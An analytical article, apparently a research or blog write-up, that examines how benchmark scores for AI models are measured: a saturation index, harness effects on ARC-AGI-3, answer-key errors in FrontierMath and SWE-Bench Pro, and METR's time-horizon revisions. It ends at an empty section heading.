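Top models' scores may be too close to separate because the models have nearly mastered a test, or because they are all stuck on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) uses "saturation" only for the first case. It calls a benchmark "stagnated" if the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the highest score that the evidence suggests is possible.

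The distinction matters because scores on a stagnant benchmark can still jump. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI benchmark as an example of stagnation that later ended. FrontierMath Tier 4 was in a similar position when GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI called that lead statistically insignificant, but scores still had plenty of room to rise and later reached 98%.

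To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

The index S falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Saturation counts as high when S is at least 0.7, very high when it is at least 0.9, and very low when it is below 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of which major developers had repeatedly used in their reports, and found high or very high saturation in 29 (48%).

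The formula uses the best score so far in place of a separate estimate of the ceiling, so five models clustered at 20% can get as high an index as five clustered at 98%. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tests, has an index of 0.99 although its top scores are only around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. The index therefore shows that the leading models score close together on the 29 benchmarks, but they may or may not have mastered the tasks.

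### How much the index depends on its error term

The index also has an unusual default formula for standard error, which uses the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because some benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and the ordinary formula would give them tiny errors and very low saturation. But a tiny error is correct for a very large test if its items are independent.

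A benchmark with 500 items, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 85% shows how much the choice matters.

| Error term | Number of items in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 22.4 | 9.9 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| Ordinary | 500 | 2.1 points | 2.40 | 0.003 | Very low |

This is a borderline case by ordinary standards. A gap of 2.4 standard errors would be significant between two models chosen in advance. But chance alone produces larger gaps between the highest and lowest of five models, so Tukey's range test requires about 2.7 standard errors. The two settings therefore put a borderline benchmark in nearly opposite categories.

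The same happens with real data. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The benchmark's index is 0.92 by default, which counts as very high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index falls to 0.14, which counts as low, even though the gap between those two models is 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Switching to the ordinary standard error would therefore not fix the index, because its categories do not correspond to a statistical test.

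Akhtar and colleagues report a similar sensitivity across their whole sample. Only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when the ordinary error replaces the default. The figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends heavily on the chosen setting, and the ordinary error would lower it. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.92, so findings about which benchmarks are more saturated than others are safer. An exception is the finding that larger tests are less saturated, since the formula lowers S as the number of items grows. Other researchers also use the default to compare tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and writing in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026).

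### Hidden tests and expert authors

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with hidden test sets, and Akhtar and Reuel's slides list private test sets among the safeguards that do not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, the Wilson interval for the true rate would run from 15% to 85%. Hidden test sets are also meant to stop models from learning the answers in advance, and a benchmark that does this can still become saturated as models improve.

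Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and several had remained unsaturated for years. The comparison is difficult because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude only that expert design may help. Expert design also doesn't offer lasting protection. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had remained unsaturated, but the best models have since scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2.

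### What a benchmark's age can show

In the study, 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years had high or very high saturation, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant. In a model that considered many properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

The pattern was much stronger in the survey by Deveci and Ataman. Only two of the benchmarks on which no developer had reached 80% were released before 2023, and both test video understanding. The two studies can differ this much because they measure different things. A top score of 80% does not mean the best models are indistinguishable.

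A benchmark's age is a rough guide to how far models have advanced since its difficulty was set. Age does not show why a score is high, because over time models improve, they get more practice on that kind of task, and answers have more chances to leak. It is also a poor guide to how long a new test will stay difficult, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. Deveci and Ataman observed that developers often stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, so its last published score may be years out of date. Current top scores, and the gaps between them, are better evidence than a release date of whether a benchmark is near its ceiling.

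### Small gains near 100%

Solving 40 Tier 4 problems instead of 36 adds less than ten points to the score, but it cuts failures from five to one, or by 80%. If that held on a larger set, it would be a major improvement in reliability, but these counts are too small to establish it.

The main part of FrontierMath has the same problem on a larger scale. With 285 problems, a rise from 94% to 97% reduces the failures from 17 to 9, and the difference is about 1.6 standard errors. The same percentages on 5,000 independent problems would differ by almost seven. More items are needed as models improve, even to detect the same proportional change:

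| Fall in the error rate | Independent items needed for a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 96 |
| 10% to 5% | 211 |
| 4% to 2% | 557 |
| 2% to 1% | 1,133 |

These figures are minimums and assume separate runs without pairing. With this many items, a model that truly halved its errors would show a significant improvement only about half the time. A paired comparison needs fewer items, but the sign test still requires at least six changed results. If a model fails only five items on a benchmark, therefore, no successor can show a significant improvement on a single run, even with a perfect score.

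## How much of the jump comes from the software around the model?

On ARC-AGI-3, the harness probably accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the most widely quoted jump, from 7.8% in July 2026 to 99.9% in September. The newer model accounts for the rest. The range is wide because the better harness seems to have helped the newer model more than the older one, so the harness's share depends on which change one counts first.

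### What the July harness discarded

A language model can use information from earlier requests only if the harness sends it again. For each move in ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends a new request with the state of the game and finds the chosen action in the model's reply. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* states that the harness accepts either free text that names an action or a structured reply with exactly one action.

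In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on these games. It found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the hidden steps before its visible reply, after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and theories behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move.

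The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell, the history could hold a little over 40 boards. A single level can easily produce more than that. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 once took about 490 actions on one level, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI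 estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The model and the games stayed the same, so the 25-point gain came from the harness. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so nobody outside the company can tell which one mattered more. OpenAI looked for faults in the harness because the score was disappointing, and developers have less reason to do that when their model scores well.

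The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but these scores don't show which model is better. Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones, where Sol had done worse in the standard harness. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because it had little time, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

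### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are the same two that OpenAI had tried on Sol. These are the results on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
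|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |

The best score was 62.7% in one harness, at maximum effort, and 99.9% in the other, at high effort. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 at high. The harness effect therefore varies with the effort setting, even for one model.

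Reasoning effort made almost no difference in the adapter, unlike in the standard harness. The semi-private set had 55 games in June, and ARC Prize runs each test only once. At that size, a score of 96.7% has a standard error of up to 2.4 points from the choice of games alone, so chance could explain all the differences between the adapter scores.

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. This suggests that much of the adapter's benefit comes from preserving a usable history of the game, not only hidden reasoning. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so this remains a guess.

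In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points higher with no reasoning than with low effort. A related guess is that a model that cannot reason privately may work out its ideas in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness discards. The difference is about two standard errors, so it could also be partly luck.

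The adapter was cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. More effort also usually lowered the total cost, perhaps because a model that has figured out a game finishes it in fewer moves. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game if it covered 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

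Newer models show the same pattern. The table combines the scores Faisal reported in December with those in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to late November.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

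ARC Prize's list does not include the harness used for each score. Fable's 97.7% almost certainly comes from a run with the adapter, since it is far above the model's standard score.

With the adapter, these models now score too close to the maximum to rank, but the standard harness still separates some of them. On the standard harness, Fable leads Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points, which is more than three standard errors even if the two runs are treated as independent. It leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, only slightly more than one standard error, so the order of those two remains uncertain.

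### 99.9% against 7.8%

After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two setups differed and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without a warning.

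That is still a 55-point rise, so TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The adapter's two memory features were not enough on their own, since Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same features.

The like-for-like comparison also requires that the standard harness stayed the same between July and September. ARC Prize announced one change to it, on 1 June, before testing either model. Under the original instructions, GPT and Gemini models often replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1", so they had no record of their earlier ideas when choosing the next action. The new instructions state explicitly that the model's reply will carry forward.

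ARC Prize did not re-test the six models it had already scored, because it estimated the cost at $40,000. GPT-5.5's score of 0.4% may therefore be lower than it would be under the new instructions. This makes the starting point of the rise somewhat uncertain, but does not affect the comparison between Sol and Astra.

There is no sign of another harness change before September. OpenAI's description of the July harness, with its visible notes and discarded reasoning, fits ARC Prize's description of the standard harness in September. There is also no sign that ARC Prize re-scored Sol in the adapter, since its list still showed Sol at 7.78% in late November.

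The budget may have changed, though. ARC Prize's stated limit is $10,000 per run, and after Opus 4.8 exceeded it in June, the foundation said it would introduce a hard spending limit for each game. Astra's runs in the standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791. If Sol had to stop at a spending limit and Astra did not, some of the 55-point difference comes from Astra's larger budget. Publishing the cost of Sol's run and the number of games that hit the limit would settle this.

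### Why the split depends on the order

Dividing the rise between model and harness requires four scores, one for each model in each harness. Three are available for the semi-private games at maximum effort, but Sol's score in the adapter is missing.

OpenAI's experiment on the public games allows a rough estimate of the software's effect. The two memory settings raised Sol's log-odds on those games by 1.4, from −1.87 to −0.48. Starting from a score of 7.8%, the same gain would take Sol to about 25.5%.

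| | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 25.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The total rise, from the top left to the bottom right, is 90.8 points. One way to divide it is to change the model first, going from 7.8% to 62.7%, and then the harness, going from 62.7% to 98.6%. Another is to change the harness first, going from 7.8% to 25.5%, and then the model. Both are correct sums, but they give different answers:

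| Order | Points from the model | Points from the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 54.9 | 35.9 |
| Harness first | About 73 | About 18 |
| Average of the two | About 64 | About 27 |

The two answers differ by about 18 points, which statisticians call the interaction:

interaction = (Astra in adapter − Astra in standard) − (Sol in adapter − Sol in standard)

The adapter added about 18 points to Sol and 36 to Astra. The difference between those gains is the interaction, and it is why the order matters. One plausible reason for the difference is that memory preserves discoveries, which helps a model more if it makes more of them. Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory, is a fair way to divide the interaction, but it is only a convention.

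The shape of the percentage scale does not seem to explain the difference, because the difference remains when the scores are converted to log-odds. The adapter raised Sol's score by about 1.4 log-odds and Astra's by about 3.7, although the second figure is imprecise because Astra's score is so close to 100%.

The estimate for Sol is uncertain too. If the settings multiplied its semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, Sol would have scored about 22%. If they added the same number of points, it would have scored about 33%. The harness-first estimate would range from about 15 to 25 points. Under all these assumptions, the model accounts for more than half of the rise.

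The evidence that better models explain the gains is even stronger over the whole period since March. The best score in the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, and the only change to that harness was to its instructions, in June. Most of the climb on ARC-AGI-3 therefore did not require the adapter. Nobody has published scores for the launch models with the adapter, so it is impossible to calculate how much the adapter alone would have raised their scores.

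### Harnesses with tools

Other developers built harnesses that do much more than preserve memory. NVIDIA used AVO, a system it had developed to speed up programs for its own chips. AVO stores results and earlier reasoning outside the model's context, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% and completed all 183 levels. It took 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than the VISTA harness used with the same model.

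The Strands project, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, got a similar result. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that writes the current board to one text file and the game's history to another. Opus 5 can search these files, write and run programs, and check its ideas before it submits a list of moves. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

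Both developers compare these results with the official 30% for Opus 5, but the 70-point difference does not isolate the effect of the harness. NVIDIA tested the 25 public games, while the official score comes from the semi-private ones. Strands does not name its set, but it probably used the public games too, since its set also had 25 games and outside developers have no access to the semi-private ones. NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting, and warns against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution.

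Correcting for the change of games is hard. ARC Prize said in June that it had designed the public games to be easier. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them against 1.5% on the semi-private set, and Sol also did better on the public games. Yet ARC Prize now describes the public games as the harder set in its testing policy. Anyone can also study the public games while building a harness. In its announcement of the first milestone prize, ARC Prize reported that one entrant had found results on the public games to be a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

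A harness that works on one game can fail on another. In an earlier test, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. AVO is less open to this objection because it came from a different field. Strands presents its harness as the one developers use in ordinary products, but its published code includes tools from PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize had used to probe ARC-AGI-3 for weaknesses.

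The ARC Prize competition provides better evidence, because entrants' systems play games that the entrants have not seen. Frieder scored 75.56% on its leaderboard in nine hours, using an openly available model on a single graphics processor. The agents tested ideas in short bursts of moves. They saved confirmed rules, useful scripts and rejected theories in files that were still available after the model's context filled up.

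In ARC Prize's own tests, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at most 5.81%. The contrast suggests that a harness with tools can make a very large difference on unseen games too. The comparison is loose because the models differ and one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights he had trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that the result came from many design and training choices, none of them decisive on its own.

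Elaborate additions to a model may not help much. Tufa Labs, which won the June milestone prize and later the competition, credited its early gains to better base models and the ability to process images. Its hand-built tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry in June achieved its best score with its extra components switched off. General abilities, such as keeping records and running code, seem to help more than detailed instructions about how to play.

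### One interface for all models, or each developer's own?

ARC Prize originally tested every model through the same minimal interface because it wanted to measure the model's general ability, not the ingenuity of people who built a system for the task. The hand-built harness failed on an unfamiliar game, which supports this choice. A common interface also makes comparisons easier to interpret, because if each company supplies its own memory software, a higher score may come from better software rather than a better model.

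ARC Prize argues that the standard harness has everything a model needs to solve a game, because the model can write down any information it will need later. The foundation believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. Fable, a current model, already scores 81.2% under them.

OpenAI argues that this interface tests its models under conditions they rarely encounter. OpenAI trains them to keep their private reasoning during a long task, and its products also preserve that reasoning. The human testers, too, remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any developer can use, and neither contains information about the games. A score without these features would mislead someone deciding whether to use Astra.

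A single interface may also favour some models over others. The June problem affected GPT and Gemini models in particular, and the adapter later added 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon but only 17 for Fable. Some of this difference arose because Fable had less room to improve, but a model that habitually writes good notes in its visible replies also loses less when the harness discards its private reasoning. The main disagreement is over whether note-taking is part of the ability under test or just a habit of presentation.

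Outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, or easily tell how much of the score depends on the developer's method of summarising. TNW objects that an assembled system scored the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But OpenAI also sells access to the memory features, so customers can use much the same system.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument in July. According to The Decoder, he said that general settings available to all users were acceptable, but that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons between companies less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs. Since September, ARC Prize has committed to reporting both harnesses, labeled separately.

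The setups answer different questions:

| Setup | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | How do models compare when each must keep its own notes through the same interface? |
| Provider Adapter | How well does a model do with the memory features that its developer offers to customers? |
| Harness with code and files, on unseen games | How well can a complete system do when people equip the model with tools? |

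The standard harness is the most useful for explaining a jump over time, because both old and new models have been scored with it. The adapter is a better guide to what customers can expect on similar tasks. Harnesses with tools come closest to showing what a model can achieve, but their scores are not directly comparable with the human baseline, because ARC Prize's testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

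## Did errors in the test, or a new version of it, move the score?

Corrections to FrontierMath probably account for most of the jump in its top scores between April and June 2026, but very little of their total rise since 2024. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks stayed the same while its scores rose, so corrections can't have caused the rise. But the tasks have so many faults that the final score is hard to interpret.

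### How a faulty item changes a score

When an answer key is wrong, a grader can mark a correct answer as wrong. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave a more general answer that also covers (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. A grader that followed the key marked GPT-5's answer wrong.

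Suppose that a share b of the items is impossible to get right, and that a model solves a share p of the others:

score = (1 − b) × p

The ceiling is 1 − b. If someone repairs the faulty items, and they turn out to be as hard as the rest, the score rises to p. With 40% of the items faulty, the effect on three models would be:

| Share of sound items solved | Score before the correction | Score after it | Gain in points |
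|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 54% | 90% | 36 |

After the correction, every model's score rises and the ranking stays the same, but the best model gains the most. Before the correction, this model would have seemed stuck at around half marks on a difficult test, when it had nearly mastered the questions without errors.

Grading errors can affect some models' scores more than others'. Omni-MATH's original grader is a language model that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the one in the answer key. When Ballon and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place among five models. On the hardest problems, the change raised one model's score by 12 points and lowered another's by about 4. Mathematicians checked 100 of the cases where the two graders disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding 14 faulty problems, the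 original grader was wrong in 96.4% of the cases they checked.

Technical failures can also lower a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists problems that counted as wrong because the connection to a model kept failing. Gemini 3 Pro lost 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems this way and scored 19%. Grok 4 had technical errors on 8 of the 48 and scored 2%. A later run without such failures could score higher even if the model had not improved.

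### FrontierMath version 2

Epoch AI's estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath rose steeply over time. Its early description of the benchmark reported that second reviews of a random sample of problems found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) says the estimate at release was 7%, and adds that Epoch AI then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released a month later, addressed errors in 42%.

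| | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The early estimates were probably too low because these problems are hard to check. A reviewer may need days to solve one independently. By 2026, models could find mistakes that specialists had missed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". It reports that all models scored higher on version 2 and that their rankings were similar, the pattern the formula predicts.

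Such an error can go unnoticed, as it did in one of the public problems. The problem statement contained a mistake, and several models gave the correct answer to the question as written, 281718171540. The grader marked them wrong because the key gave the answer to the question the author had meant to ask. When several models independently give the same "wrong" answer, that is a reason to check the key.

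The errors also affect an earlier estimate of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its test runs and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1-3 at least once. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and estimated that another 20% were too hard for the models of the time. Version 2 implies that only 162 to 172 of the 290 problems were free of the errors it addressed. That is about as many as models had solved, though not necessarily the same problems. Some of the 20% probably went unsolved because of errors rather than difficulty.

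### How much of the rise could the revision explain?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives Tier 4 scores on version 1 of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 and 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, or 17 and 19 of the 48 private problems. The revision removed seven private problems and corrected twelve in the whole tier. It would have changed each score the most if the model had solved none of these nineteen problems before and then solved all twelve corrected ones.

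| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Seven unsolved problems removed | 17 of 41 (41%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| All twelve corrected problems also solved | 29 of 41 (71%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |

The revision alone could therefore have doubled GPT-5.5's score. When version 2 came out in June, Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88% (36 of 41 problems), 48 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April. The revision could explain up to 36 of those points. If it explains all 36, the remaining gap is five problems (36 versus 31), which is small enough to be chance.

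This is an upper limit, and weaker models gained much less, because a corrected problem helps only a model that can solve it. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems in its first run in Epoch AI's harness. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader and credited the model with one more, which would make seven, or 15%. On version 2 it solved eight of 41, or 19.5%, according to Epoch AI's benchmark data. Half of that gain comes from the smaller number of problems, and the other half from one more solution.

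Scores on the main set, Tiers 1-3, rose about 35 points, from GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% on version 1 in April to Fable 5's 87% on version 2 in June. If a third of the version 1 problems were impossible to get right, GPT-5.5 Pro had solved about 79% of the others, and the newer model accounts for only about 8 of the 35 points. If every problem that Epoch AI later corrected or removed was impossible, the newer model accounts for none of them. Its actual share may fall outside this range, because repaired problems can be easier or harder than the rest.

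Over the full 22 months, however, the revision accounts for little of the rise in FrontierMath's best score, from about 2% on version 1 to 94% on version 2. Even if 43% of the original problems in Tiers 1-3 were impossible, the first models would have scored only about 3.5% on a sound test. That would reduce the rise from 92 points to about 90, and the average pace from 0.30 log-odds a month to 0.28. The errors mainly changed the timing of the rise, by holding scores down until the June 2026 correction revealed the hidden progress all at once.

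Version 2 also seems to have removed the artificial ceiling on Tier 4 scores. In late September, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 private problems in Epoch AI's test, so a strong model can match the answer key on every one of them.

### SWE-Bench Pro: 80% on a test with broken tasks

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the project files, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers assessed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

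OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had also found serious faults. It withdrew the recommendation after the new audit.

The faults fall into four groups, and they do not all lower the score:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the instructions never mention | Lower |
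| Underspecified prompt | The instructions omit a requirement that the tests enforce | Lower |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Lower |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass | Higher |

In one task, the model must convert entries in a table of contents to text. The instructions specify the format down to the spacing, and their example begins with one space. The hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

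If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. Yet Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, according to a comparison of developers' figures by R&D World (2026). That is equivalent to passing 587 tasks. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must have passed many broken ones too:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
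| Fewest broken tasks that Mythos 5 can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is low-coverage tests | About 30 | About 69 |

Low-coverage tests explain part of this. But even if Mythos 5 passed every task with such tests, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the first count, or 36 by the second. A model can sometimes pass an unfair task. When the instructions leave out a function's name, for example, it may find the project's usual naming style in nearby files and guess the name correctly.

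Memorization is another possible explanation, because a model trained on the project's real fix could reproduce details that the instructions omit. Ballon and colleagues found an example in Omni-MATH, where one problem is to find the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problem statements at a 2023 competition. Nobody could work that out without the question papers, but GPT-5 gave the expected answer.

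The same counts show that the rise was not confined to broken tasks. The launch score of 23.3% is 170 tasks, so the starting model passed at most 170 of the 482 tasks that the engineers counted as sound, or 35%. Mythos 5 passed at least 338 of them, or 70%, even if it also passed every broken task. The score on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled. This assumes that the audit found all the faults, but it may have missed some because the reviewers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged.

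OpenAI had an interest in the result, because GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% was almost 22 points below Mythos 5's. The tasks are public, though, so others can check OpenAI's examples.

The start and end scores also come from different harnesses. Scale Labs measured the 23.3% by running GPT-5 in a harness called SWE-Agent, whereas the 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a standard harness, the top score in September 2026 was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. The leaderboard did not include the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the harness.

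### New tasks can change a trend

A revision can make progress look faster even if no model has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, is a new version of the test that estimates the length of tasks models can complete half the time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework.

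METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Older models tended to lose and newer ones to gain:

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

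GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth in the time horizon over two years from about 21-fold to about 48-fold.

METR considers the new set of tasks better, but attributes the faster trend to a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain. People had completed only 5 of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the others.

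To separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software, METR tested three models in all four combinations. This is the complete comparison that is missing for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The time horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
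| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks add 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. The software makes little difference on the new tasks, and METR concludes that it explains only a small share of the revised estimates. The individual figures are very uncertain. For example, the interval for o3 on the old tasks in Inspect runs from 39 to 150 minutes.

### The same answers, a different calculation

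METR's next correction, in March 2026, changed neither the tasks nor the models' results. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting an S-curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The calculation penalized steep curves, a common way to prevent extreme estimates, but METR had made the penalty too strong, which flattened the curves. A strong model passes most of the available tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR.

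The effect is this large because the test is saturated. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence of where a very strong model's curve should fall. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate dropped to 9 hours, because better results on easy tasks made the curve steeper and it fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

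Other reasonable choices matter just as much for this model:

- Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduces its time horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the change comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.
- Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths would lower the figure by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this.
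- Other shapes of curve lower the time horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

Most of these estimates still lie within the published confidence intervals, which often run from half to double the central figure. A new record 20% above the old one could therefore come from the method of calculation alone.

### When an index replaces its parts

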